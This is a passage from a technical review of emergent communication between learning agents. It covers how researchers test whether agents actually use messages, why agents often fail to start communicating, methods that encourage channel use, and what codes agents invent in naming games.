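| Receiver | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the coin and ignores messages | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
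| Follows messages | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Joins or avoids the sender, depending on a second coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Lowe and colleagues pointed out that instantaneous coordination averages over situations, so it can miss a receiver that responds differently in each (last row). They still classed a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening. The first row is a counterexample to that claim, since two agents that see the same thing can appear to coordinate through messages.

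### Measuring causal influence correctly

The causal influence figures in this example give both messages equal weight. Lowe and colleagues' published procedure weights each message by the sender's probability of sending it. On heads, the sender always sends m₀, so m₁ gets no weight and the result is zero even for a receiver that follows every message. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) describes a related measure, Message Effect, which draws the alternative messages from a separate distribution. The paper's test for two-way communication requires each agent to influence the other at least once during a conversation.

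Published CIC values are also easy to misread because their scales differ. Lowe and colleagues reported an average CIC of 1.408 in the smallest matrix games. Mutual information normally has a minimum of zero, but their minimum was 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages (four), so only the difference of 0.022 indicates influence.

If the receiver has a memory, the researcher must hold the memory fixed too, as Jaques and colleagues explain. Otherwise, earlier events could affect both the message and the response. They also found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. An average over a whole episode can hide these bursts of influence.

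Influence can also change during training. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) applied CIC to a guide that sent messages to a learner in a simulated navigation task. The messages strongly affected the learner's actions early on, but the effect faded as the learner grew more confident, so a test at the end of training would have missed most of it.

The basic version of CIC measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action. For longer tasks, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few alternative messages and following their effects over several steps. They also note that an agent cannot be listening if all its network weights on incoming messages are zero. Nonzero weights don't show that it is listening, since the receivers in their experiments had sizeable message weights and still ignored almost all messages. Researchers have also used some of these measures as training rewards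 to help agents begin communicating.

### Silencing, shuffling and forcing messages

Other interventions change the messages of trained agents and measure how well they then do the task. In the Lewis game with state probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose that the agents have learned a perfect code, with m₀ for the common state and m₁ for the rare one. The tests then give these results:

| Messages the receiver gets | Success rate |
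|---|---|
| The sender's own | 1.00 |
| Shuffled between rounds | 0.82 |
| Always m₀ | 0.90 |
| Always m₁ | 0.10 |
| None, after training without a channel | 0.90 at best |

Silencing replaces every message with zeros or an empty signal. If performance stays the same, the trained agents do not depend on the channel. Lowe and colleagues warn that a drop is harder to interpret, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. A receiver that has never encountered silence may do badly even if the messages contained no useful information. The table omits the success rate for silencing because it depends on how the network reacts to the silence.

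Shuffling gives the receiver real messages from other rounds or other agents. The symbols are still familiar and just as frequent, so a drop in performance means that the match between message and situation matters. In a game from *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), the receiver had to learn a private target from the sender. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50% with none.

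But shuffled messages mislead a receiver that relies on them. In the Lewis example, the receiver gets m₀ 90% of the time whatever the state, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This 18-point drop overstates the channel's value, which is 10 points in this game.

Replacing every message with the same symbol removes all information while keeping the receiver's input familiar. If performance does not change, the receiver needs at most the presence of a message, not its content. The choice of symbol matters, as the results for m₀ and m₁ show, so researchers should try every symbol. This also reveals how the receiver interprets each one. Eccles and colleagues used forced messages in a game called Treasure Hunt.

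A more specific test is to change the content and check for a predicted result. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a task in which one agent knows which of ten codes is needed and another has the list of codes. The researchers alter an entry in the list and check whether the first agent's answer changes to match. To test the sender, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes changing the sender's state and counting how often its usual message changes. It also pairs agents with the wrong partners, since a learned code should be little help to a receiver that does not know it.

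All these tests measure whether trained agents rely on messages, not whether the task requires them. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), agents planning routes in mazes did much worse in large teams when the researchers shuffled their messages. The paper notes that agents retrained with a different kind of message might do better than the shuffled-message results suggest. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), simulated robots used messages while learning but then had to act without them. Their reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on one task and did not fall on another. The paper concludes that only a model trained without messages would show whether a task needs them. Lowe and colleagues likewise recommend training every algorithm from scratch both with and without the channel.

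### Choosing a fair baseline

Retraining agents without a channel shows how much the channel helps only if those agents learn a sensible strategy. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) describe a task in which a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. Without messages, the trained vehicle never succeeded. It had learned to stand still, taking a small penalty at each step until time ran out. Chauhan and Bera therefore wrote a simple controller that drove to one sector and looked around. It found the goal 24.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, because it had no time to reach a second sector. Agents with a learned two-bit channel succeeded 98.3% of the time, which is about 74 percentage points better than the controller. Comparing them with the stationary vehicle would have put the channel's benefit at about 98 points.

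An upper reference, which shows how much a good code could help, is just as useful. In a second task, two robot arms carried a bar to a target that only one of them could see. With 25 training runs per condition, success averaged 49.4% without messages and 56.2% with a learned two-bit code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Chauhan and Bera instead programmed the sender to name the target's sector, also using two bits, success rose to 93.6%. Communication could therefore help in this task, but the agents had failed to find a useful code, which Chauhan and Bera attribute to the joint exploration problem. In a third task, two humanoid robots carried a box by fixed handles and succeeded 99.9% of the time without messages, because each could already feel where the other was going. No protocol could have improved on that by a meaningful amount.

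The same two references also help in judging the size of differences between algorithms. In one test in *HiComm* (2026), agents without communication scored 1,436 and agents that could see everything scored 1,763, so there were 327 points to gain from communication. Three communication methods scored 1,517, 1,527 and 1,623, achieving 25%, 28% and 57% of that gain. According to the paper, this range is too narrow to separate the methods clearly on reward alone.

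### Separating content from the presence of a message

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) adapted these measures to language models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. Such a model may respond to any additional input, whatever it contains. This response would count as positive listening under Lowe and colleagues' definition, which compares a message with an empty one.

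Zhang and Emu therefore added a form of shuffling. They gave the receiver a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different question in the same test. This divides the total effect of the channel into two parts:

(real message − no message) = (other question's message − no message) + (real message − other question's message)

The first part is the effect of receiving any such message, and the second is the effect of its content. Zhang and Emu tested a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

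| Model and test | Total effect | Any message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Larger model, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Smaller model, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Larger model, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the channel seems to make almost no difference because the message's content helped about as much as its presence hurt. In the last row, most of the gain remained when the message was about the wrong question. Each row had only 40 to 100 questions, and the content effect was clearly above zero only for the smaller model.

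Zhang and Emu also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the smaller model did no better with the sender's message than with its own, so the useful content did not have to come from a second agent. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message.

They also found that a message can strongly affect the receiver without being useful. In some runs, messages greatly changed the receiver's prediction of the first word of its answer without improving accuracy. In others, accuracy rose even though the messages hardly changed that prediction.

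## Credit assignment: why agents often fail to start communicating

At the start of training, a sender's messages carry no information, and a receiver has no reason to respond to them. Because of this joint exploration problem, the channel often stays unused even when successful communication would raise the reward. The agents also face a credit assignment problem because they have to work out which message, if any, helped earn a reward.

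### How weak the learning signal is

In the Lewis game with two equally likely states, the strength of the signal can be calculated exactly. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that the sender sends m₁ in states s₁ and s₀. Let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities that the receiver takes action a₁ after m₁ and m₀. In s₁, the pair succeeds with probability q₀ + p₁(q₁ − q₀). In s₀, it succeeds with probability 1 − q₀ − p₀(q₁ − q₀). The expected reward is the average of the two:

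R = 1/2 + (p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀)/2

The difference p₁ − p₀ measures how informative the messages are, and q₁ − q₀ measures how strongly the receiver responds to them. If the sender raises p₁ slightly, R changes by (q₁ − q₀)/2 times that amount, which is zero if the receiver ignores the messages. If the receiver raises q₁, R changes in proportion to p₁ − p₀, which is zero if the messages carry no information. When both differences are zero, neither agent has a gradient to learn from.

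Random starting values usually differ a little. If the sender's and receiver's differences are both 0.1, the expected reward is 0.505, only 0.005 more than guessing. Each reward is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so even an average over 10,000 games has a standard error of 0.005. The sender's comparison is easier, because in s₁ one symbol succeeds 55% of the time and the other 45%. After 50 tries of each symbol, this 10-point gap equals its standard error. If the receiver's difference is only 0.01, reaching the same ratio takes 5,000 tries of each.

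Weak communication can still grow. Under gradient learning, each difference changes at a rate proportional to the other. If both have the same sign, they reinforce each other and grow at an increasing rate. If the signs differ, the receiver interprets the sender's weak code backwards. As each agent adapts to the other, both differences shrink until the weaker one changes sign, and then they grow together. Agents in this game therefore do not stay stuck in babbling, which is consistent with Argiento and colleagues' proof that urn learners almost surely reach a working code.

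### When the receiver is right to ignore messages

Babbling is harder to escape if one state is more likely than the other. Suppose that s₀ has probability 0.9 and s₁ has probability 0.1. After a message m, the receiver should take a₁ only if

0.1 × P(m | s₁) > 0.9 × P(m | s₀)

The message must therefore be more than nine times as likely in the rare state as in the common one before it should change the receiver's action. A sender that uses m₁ 60% of the time in the rare state and 40% in the common one has a ratio of only 1.5. Even a sender that always uses m₁ in the rare state must use it less than one-ninth of the time in the common one. Below the required ratio, the receiver does best to take a₀ whichever message it receives, and the sender gets no feedback. Small changes in the sender's behaviour make no difference, so babbling is locally stable.

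Eccles and colleagues point out that, in general, if a task has a single best policy without communication, a receiver should ignore messages from a sender that is close to random. Many algorithms also reward agents for unpredictable choices to keep them exploring, which pushes the sender back towards randomness. Exploration by the receiver does not solve the problem either, because if it tries a₁ at random equally often after both symbols, q₁ − q₀ is still zero.

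Penalties for using messages make it harder for agents to start communicating. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues) analyses a game in which both agents earn 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, while the sender loses some reward for speaking and the receiver for listening. Before these penalties, each agent's expected reward from an exchange is (p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀), where the first difference measures how much the sender's message depends on what it sees, and the second how much the receiver's guess depends on the message. In the simulations, all four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6, so the expected reward was at most 0.04 at first. If an agent's penalty is larger than that, it initially does better by not using the channel, and it may stop using it before chance produces a usable code. Success became rarer as the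 penalties rose. Agents did much better if they could see each other's rewards and model each other's choices, although pairs in which both tried to think two steps ahead agreed only about half the time.

An agent that signals through its ordinary actions can also have to give up reward to do so. In an example from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender must convey one of two equally likely messages by choosing an action worth 4, 3 or 0. The receiver sees the action and earns ζ for naming the correct message. If the sender always takes the action worth 4, the receiver can only guess, and their expected total is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender uses the actions worth 4 and 3 for the two messages, the expected total is 3.5 + ζ, which is higher whenever ζ is above 1. But if the sender first learns to always take the action worth 4, the receiver has no reason to attend to its actions,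 and the sender then has no reason to start signalling.

Babbling is less stable if the receiver can adjust its action by small amounts. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses a sender that uses Q-learning to report a number. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always acts on its best estimate of the number. Even a faint link between message and number shifts this estimate slightly, so the sender gets feedback immediately. When the sender and receiver want the same outcome, every stable result of learning conveys substantial information. In the paper's baseline setting, learning achieves at least 98% of the possible gain, even if the sender's messages start out uninformative.

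The receiver in this model never has to learn, which removes half of the joint exploration problem. But exploration still interferes with communication, because when some messages are random, the receiver chooses more cautious numbers, the sender exaggerates to compensate, and different extreme values end up with the same message.

Garrido-Merchán argues that a training run with an unused channel has converged correctly, though to the wrong equilibrium. On this view, the agents need a way to select a better equilibrium, and a larger channel or better optimiser will not help. This describes the game with unequal states well. With equal states, the main obstacle is a weak signal, which longer training may overcome.

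### Delay, larger teams and partners that change

In a Lewis game, the reward follows the message immediately. In a longer task, standard algorithms evaluate a choice by all the rewards that follow it, so every later choice by every agent adds noise to the evaluation.

In a simple model, each of n agents adds an independent random amount to the team's reward. The standard deviation of the total grows with √n, so the number of episodes needed to detect the effect of one message grows in proportion to n. A team of 20 would need ten times as many episodes as a pair. Messages also add noise. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* that agents receive random messages until a code forms, which makes it harder for them to learn anything else.

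Communication is also harder to learn when the sender and receiver learn at the same time. Suppose that a sender uses m₁ 60% of the time in s₁ and 40% in s₀ for 1,000 games, then reverses these rates for the next 1,000. A receiver that gives all 2,000 games equal weight will find no link between message and state, although there was one in each half. Lőrincz and colleagues note that an agent with a fixed policy acts as a teacher for the other, and that the difficulty arises when both learn at about the same speed.

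### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL's independent learners and added one term to the sender's training loss and another to the receiver's. These terms gave each agent an incentive to use the channel even before its partner was using it.

The sender's term encourages messages that vary overall but depend on the situation. Let H(m) be the entropy of all its messages, and H(m | x) the entropy that remains once its history x is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, but maximizing it directly gave poor results. Eccles and colleagues suspected that this was because the best solutions are fully deterministic, where the gradient becomes infinite, and because small steps cannot always lead from one such solution to another. They instead minimized

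−λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

where λ is a weight and the target is usually about half the maximum entropy. With four symbols, the maximum is two bits and the target one bit. A sender would meet it by using all four symbols equally often overall while choosing evenly between two in any given situation.

The algorithm learns to predict what the receiver would do without messages and rewards the receiver for departing from that prediction. If the receiver would go left with probability 0.5 without messages but goes left with probability 0.9 after m₁, the term is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8.

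Neither term specifies what a message should mean. A sender can satisfy its term by reporting useless details, and most ways of responding to messages are harmful. The terms only get the agents to use the channel, and the agents have to learn a useful code from the task's reward.

In the first test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit. The sender chose one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to name the sum of the digits. Without communication, the best possible average reward is 0.1, and Eccles and colleagues called a run good if it ended above 0.2. They trained 50 pairs in each condition:

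| Added term | Digit sums: good runs | Digit sums: reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs | Treasure Hunt: reward in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| Receiver's | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 13.94 |
| Sender's | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.14 |

During the digit test, Eccles and colleagues also calculated how much the receiver could gain from the sender's current messages, and how much the sender could gain from the receiver's current responses. Without the added terms, both possible gains stayed low throughout training. With the receiver's term, the sender's possible gain rose first and the receiver's followed, while the sender's term reversed that order. These results are direct evidence for the mechanism in the Lewis formula, where each agent's signal depends on the other's behaviour. A bonus for senders that influence receivers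 produced no good runs.

Treasure Hunt is a longer game of 500 steps. One agent can find treasure in any of four tunnels but cannot reach it, while the other can reach it but would take a long time to find it alone. The agents earn a reward for each treasure, and each can send one of five symbols per step. A run counted as good if its reward was above 13, the highest reward in 50 runs without communication.

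Many successful pairs still settled on a poor code. In the median run with both terms, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. If it was not, its partner had to search the other three. The partner did respond to this report, arriving after 36 steps on average instead of 101 when the researchers forced the symbol for the rightmost tunnel. In the best run, the symbols distinguished several tunnels. The added terms therefore help agents start communicating but do not ensure that they find the best code.

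### A comparison with unequal channels

A hand-designed code can show how much a learned one falls short if both use the same channel, but *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared two channels of very different sizes. Two agents on a grid had to occupy two different goals but could see only nearby cells. In the learned condition, each agent sent one bit per step. In the engineered condition, each agent simulated its own next three steps and compressed the plan into eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 24 bits.

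| Grid | No messages | Learned, 1 bit | Engineered, 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Hill and colleagues attribute the gap partly to credit assignment, since a learner has to connect a single bit with a delayed reward. A shortage of bits could also explain the gap, but training failed when they widened the learned channel. Only agents that sent a single symbol from an alphabet of two or three had success rates above 1%. These failures point to a problem in learning, because a wider channel can always carry the narrow code. Channel size does not fully explain the failures, since the agents in the engineered condition also learned what their symbols meant, using 24 bits.

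The learned bit may not have helped much. On a smaller grid, setting all messages to 0 after training lowered success only from 31.9% to 30.3%. Two agents can also find the goals by searching, so the zero scores without messages may reflect failed training rather than a need for communication.

### Designed and learned senders with the same two bits

In their task with two robot arms and a bar, Chauhan and Bera gave the designed sender and the learned one the same channel of two bits per decision. In both cases, the receiver had to learn how to respond. The main learned system used a form of DIAL that replaces each message with the nearest of four learned codes. These are average success rates over 25 training runs:

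| Sender | Success |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed message | 98.4% |
| Designed, 2 bits | 93.6% |
| Learned, 2 bits, starting with a trained receiver | 85.7% |
| Learned with RIAL, 2 bits | 69.1% |
| Learned, main system, 2 bits | 56.2% |
| No messages | 49.4% |
| Learned with the straight-through noisy unit, 2 bits | 48.6% |

The designed sender shows that two bits are enough for the task, so a shortage of bits cannot explain the learned senders' low scores. The main system's lead over silence is plausibly at most 20.2 points, well below the designed sender's 44.1. RIAL clearly beat silence, so learning did not fail altogether, but RIAL still scored 24.5 points below the designed sender.

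Runs tended to either mostly succeed or mostly fail, a split not visible in the averages. It appeared both in silent pairs and in pairs using the main learned system, with a few more successes when the channel was open. Averaged over the middle half of runs, the success rate was 100% with the designed sender, 48.2% with the learned one and 36.8% without messages.

### Giving the sender a trained listener

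The learned sender may have failed because the channel could not represent a good code, because training could not find one, or because training found one and then lost it. To separate these explanations, Chauhan and Bera paired an untrained sender with a receiver that already responded to the designed code. Average success rose from 56.2% to 85.7%. Of the 25 paired runs, 16 improved, two got worse and seven stayed the same.

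The channel can therefore represent a good code, and further training does not destroy it. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the difficulty is finding it. This result fits the Lewis formula, in which a responsive receiver gives the sender a gradient from the first step.

The size of the improvement is less certain, as they acknowledge. The new pairs inherited both agents' movement skills and the receiver's responses, and trained for 30 million steps in total instead of 15 million. Comparing them with a silent pair that had the same movement skills and total training would show how much of the improvement came from communication.

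The experiments used only one family of learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and did not test longer training. Longer training may matter, because the learned senders used only one symbol for about the first 2 million steps. One channel that seemed to have failed, with 38% success, reached 98% by 13 million steps.

### Information through physical contact

The gap between the designed and learned senders depended on the task. With a drone and a ground vehicle, which could not touch each other, the designed sender led by only 1.7 points. With two humanoid robots, there was no gap. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to physical coupling, which is how strongly the agents affect each other through shared objects. The humanoids are tightly coupled through the box they carry, so they do not need messages. The ground vehicle learns about the goal only through messages, so it has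 a strong reason to use them.

The bar task lies in between. The arms affect each other through friction, and about half of attempts succeed without messages. A receiver with a fairly good strategy of its own has little reason to respond to weak messages, as in the Lewis game with unequal states, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

The three tasks also differ in their robots and goals, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of coupling. In the bar task, Chauhan and Bera hid the bar's position and movement from the receiving arm. This information would have revealed where the arm's partner was steering. Running the same task with the information available would test their explanation directly. They had not yet done so, so the role of coupling is plausible but unproven.

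### Codes that other partners cannot read

Successful pairs also developed codes that worked only with their own partners. In the drone task, Chauhan and Bera took senders and receivers from 25 separate runs and tried all 600 mixed pairings. Original pairs succeeded 98.0% of the time, while mixed pairs succeeded only 14.4%, less often than the simple controller that used no messages (24.2%).

If the codes had differed only in which symbol stood for which sector, swapping the symbols would have restored the lost success. The best single relabelling recovered just 17.3% of it, and a shuffled control, which should have recovered none, recovered 8.6%. The symbols carried a mixture of the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle should steer.

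Three theorems in the same paper describe the best protocols for a team whose messages have a limited number of bits:

- **What to send:** The best message depends on what matters for the receiver's choice, which may be much less than the sender sees. A code that tries to reproduce the sender's whole observation can waste bits. In a small example that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, such a code lost 47% of the value of communicating.
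- **How losses add up:** If a small error enters at each step but the agents' beliefs tend to correct themselves, the total loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling the length of the task then doubles the loss. In the worst case, errors persist and the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, so it quadruples.
- **Whether the best code is unique:** Under certain conditions, all the best protocols are relabellings of one another, though the relabelling may change with the context that the agents share. One condition is that codes with different meanings do not tie for the highest reward. In one small example, the best protocol was unique in this sense with two or four symbols but not with three.

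In the experiment, agents from different runs could not understand each other even after relabelling. The uniqueness theorem might suggest that a suitable relabelling would work, but this result does not refute it. The researchers relabelled by context, dividing the steps into four groups, and two groups had too few steps to estimate a relabelling (about nine per pair in one and about two in the other). The theorem also concerns the best possible protocols, and learning can stop at others.

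### Centralised critics and counterfactual baselines

A centralised critic is a network that takes every agent's observations as input during training and estimates the expected return. Each agent compares the actual return with this estimate, which removes some of the noise caused by its partners' behaviour.

A counterfactual baseline, which COMA uses, isolates one agent's contribution. The critic estimates the return for the choice the agent made, then subtracts the average estimate over all the choices it might have made, while holding the other agents' choices fixed:

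Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with a′ᵢ in place of aᵢ)

Suppose that in state s₁ of the Lewis game, the receiver takes the right action 55% of the time after m₁ and 45% after m₀. If the sender uses both symbols equally often, the average success rate is 0.5. An accurate critic therefore credits m₁ with +0.05 and m₀ with −0.05, without the random variation of individual rewards. If the receiver ignores messages, both symbols have the same value, so each gets zero credit. Better credit assignment can make a weak signal easier to detect, but it cannot create one when messages have no effect.

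The evidence supports this. When Chauhan and Bera used a centralised critic in the bar task, learned senders succeeded 53.1% of the time, about the same as before, and stayed 44.7 percentage points behind designed senders. Vanneste and colleagues' earlier COMA agents also failed to learn a protocol when they treated messages as actions. Eccles and colleagues add that agents trained with a centralised critic are no longer independent learners, and that the approach may not scale well to large teams.

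### Learning messages without reward

Another way to avoid the joint exploration problem is to give messages a meaning before any agent responds to them. Lin and colleagues did this by training senders to compress their observations with a network called an autoencoder. The receiver then only has to learn how to use the messages.

The researchers tested this on three tasks: a naming game with small photographs, a task in which two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one, and a task in which three agents searched a grid for a goal. In the grid search, fewer steps were better.

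| Method | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| The same, with Eccles and colleagues' terms | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder messages | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The autoencoder did best throughout. Its reward in the photograph game was still low, but agents that sent their full internal state uncompressed did no better there (0.346), so limited message capacity was probably not the main cause of the low reward.

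Lin and colleagues found that training the autoencoder further with reward lowered performance on two tasks and made no difference on the third. Training for longer or alternating between the autoencoding and reward objectives did not help. They suggest that the joint exploration problem returns once the sender's messages also depend on reward.

Chauhan and Bera's first theorem shows that such a code can be wasteful when bits are scarce. In their drone task, an autoencoder succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% for RIAL. Lin and colleagues also assume that all agents have the same architecture.

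Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea. Each agent learns to predict its own observation xᵢ from all the agents' messages m together. It maximizes

log P(xᵢ | m) − D(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

where the first term measures the accuracy of this prediction. The second is a penalty that grows as the agent's message probabilities Q depart from a fixed distribution P, which here makes all symbols equally likely. Reward trains the agent's actions but not its messages.

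In one test, only one of two agents saw whether the correct choice was left or right. Each agent then chose, and they earned reward only if both were right. Agents that treated messages as actions learned to communicate, but they learned more slowly than agents using the new method and ended with lower reward.

Yoshida and Taniguchi then rewarded each agent only for its own choice: 1 if it was right and −0.1 if it was wrong. The informed agent's messages therefore had no effect on its own reward, even if the other agent listened. Without communication, the best expected total is 1.45, with 1 from the informed agent and 0.45 from the other agent, which has to guess. Agents that treated messages as actions did no better than agents without messages, while the new method came close to the maximum of 2.

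The method also helped in a game where a stationary agent saw buried rewards that only its partner could dig up. Replacing the messages with random ones or zeros after training lowered performance in both tests, so the agents were using the messages' content. The informed agents shared what they knew because the training objective made their messages informative. These results do not show that an agent free to choose its messages for its own benefit would also share what it knows.

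## What codes agents invent in naming games

The codes in Chauhan and Bera's drone task were hard to decipher because they mixed the goal's position with steering directions. Naming games avoid this problem because the agents only describe and identify objects. Nearly half of the 181 publications reviewed in *Emergent Language* deal with the referential game, the most common type of naming game.

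### The standard experiment

One round of a naming game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a target object, such as a photograph or a combination of colour and shape.
2. The sender sees the target and composes a message from a fixed alphabet, usually with a fixed number of symbols.
3. The receiver gets the message. In a referential game, it picks the target from a set of candidates, and the wrong ones are called distractors. In a reconstruction game, it has no candidates and must rebuild the object from the message.
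4. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver is right and 0 otherwise.

The two versions differ mainly in difficulty. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes them as two ends of a spectrum, because a receiver that chooses among all possible objects is effectively rebuilding the target.

A naming game is a larger Lewis game. It isolates inventing a shared code from other skills because each round takes one step, no agent moves and the agents share one reward.

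Many researchers also show the receiver the right answer after each training round, so only the sender has to learn from reward. This eases the joint exploration problem, so such games are better evidence of which codes form than of how hard it is to start communicating.

### Naming photographs

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had two agents play with photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. An existing image-recognition network converted the photographs into lists of numbers for the agents. Both agents saw the same two photographs, each of a different kind of object, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol from an alphabet of 10 or 100. Both agents learned from reward alone.

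The trained agents succeeded in 99% to 100% of rounds. Senders built as general-purpose networks used only two symbols even when 100 were available, while those designed to compare the two images feature by feature used up to 58.

To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. The objects belonged to 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. The researchers measured purity, the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group. With 58 symbols, purity was 46%, compared with 19% expected by chance. With two symbols, it was 21%, compared with 6% by chance. The two symbols seemed to separate living from non-living things, though not cleanly.

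Those meanings cannot explain the 99% success rate. If the two symbols stood for two fixed groups, the receiver would have to guess whenever both photographs came from the same group. That would happen at least half the time, so the agents would succeed in at most 75% of rounds. The sender must therefore have chosen its symbol by comparing the two photographs, much as a person might say "the brighter one".

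Lazaridou and colleagues then made such comparisons harder by showing the agents different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the target was a dog, for example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The success rate stayed between 92% and 100%. Purity rose slightly in all four configurations, but the purity expected by chance rose too, and the margin over chance grew in only one configuration.

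The researchers made the code more readable by also training the sender to label photographs with 100 ordinary object names. When people saw the sender's word and two new photographs, they picked the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some words fitted only loosely, such as "dolphin" for a stretch of sea. The recognisable meanings came from the labels, since the game alone gave the sender no reason to use English words.

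### Success on random noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both games and examined how the networks represented the images. They calculated how similar each pair of images was in the original input, in the sender's network and in the receiver's network, then correlated the three sets of similarities.

In successful runs of the same-image game, the sender and receiver came to agree on which photographs were similar, but moved away from what the photographs showed. Their similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. For instance, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input but 0.94 in the sender.

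Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table shows success rates for the best run of each game:

| Trained with | Tested with same images | Tested with different images | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents communicated well about noise images, which contained no objects. When the researchers made the other image in a pair the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which again suggests that the sender was comparing the two images.

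The noise test shows that the agents did not need concepts to succeed, but their symbols may still have been related to concepts when they saw photographs. Training with different images helped them in the game meant to require concepts (83% versus 72%), although only 19 of 100 runs of that game succeeded at least 80% of the time.

Other designs give better results. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained two networks on large-scale image identification. The networks developed a partly interpretable code that also worked for kinds of object they had not seen in training.

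### Restricting vocabulary and memory

Photographs make it hard to say what a perfect code would look like. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used 64 artificial objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. A questioner had to find out two attributes of a hidden object, such as its colour and shape. An answerer saw the object but did not know which attributes the questioner needed. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one.

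When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies as a code number for the whole object. The agents were always right about objects from training, but they got both attributes of new objects right only 25.6% of the time, because they had no code numbers for those objects.

Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols, one for each attribute, and 12 answer symbols, one for each colour, style and shape. They expected each symbol to acquire one of these meanings, but the questioner used its first question to tell the answerer which two attributes mattered. The two replies together identified one of the 16 possible combinations, and the second reply meant nothing without the first. The agents still did poorly with new objects.

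A compositional code formed only when the researchers cut the answer symbols to four and erased the answerer's memory between rounds, so that each reply could depend only on the object and the current question. One question symbol came to mean shape, another colour and the third style. The reply "1" meant blue after the question about colour and triangle after the question about shape.

Success with new objects rose to 74.4%, although the test used only about 13 objects. Two replies, each chosen from four symbols, allow exactly 16 combinations, the same as the number of possible answers, so few perfect codes other than a compositional one are possible under these restrictions. The experiment shows how a designer can force agents to use a compositional code, but the agents did not settle on one when they were free to use other codes.

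### Long messages for common objects

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether agents would follow it. Their game had 1,000 objects. The most common was the target 13% of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The sender could end its message at any point up to a limit of 30 symbols.

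These are the average lengths with an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighted by how often each message or word occurs:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| The 1,000 most common English words | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

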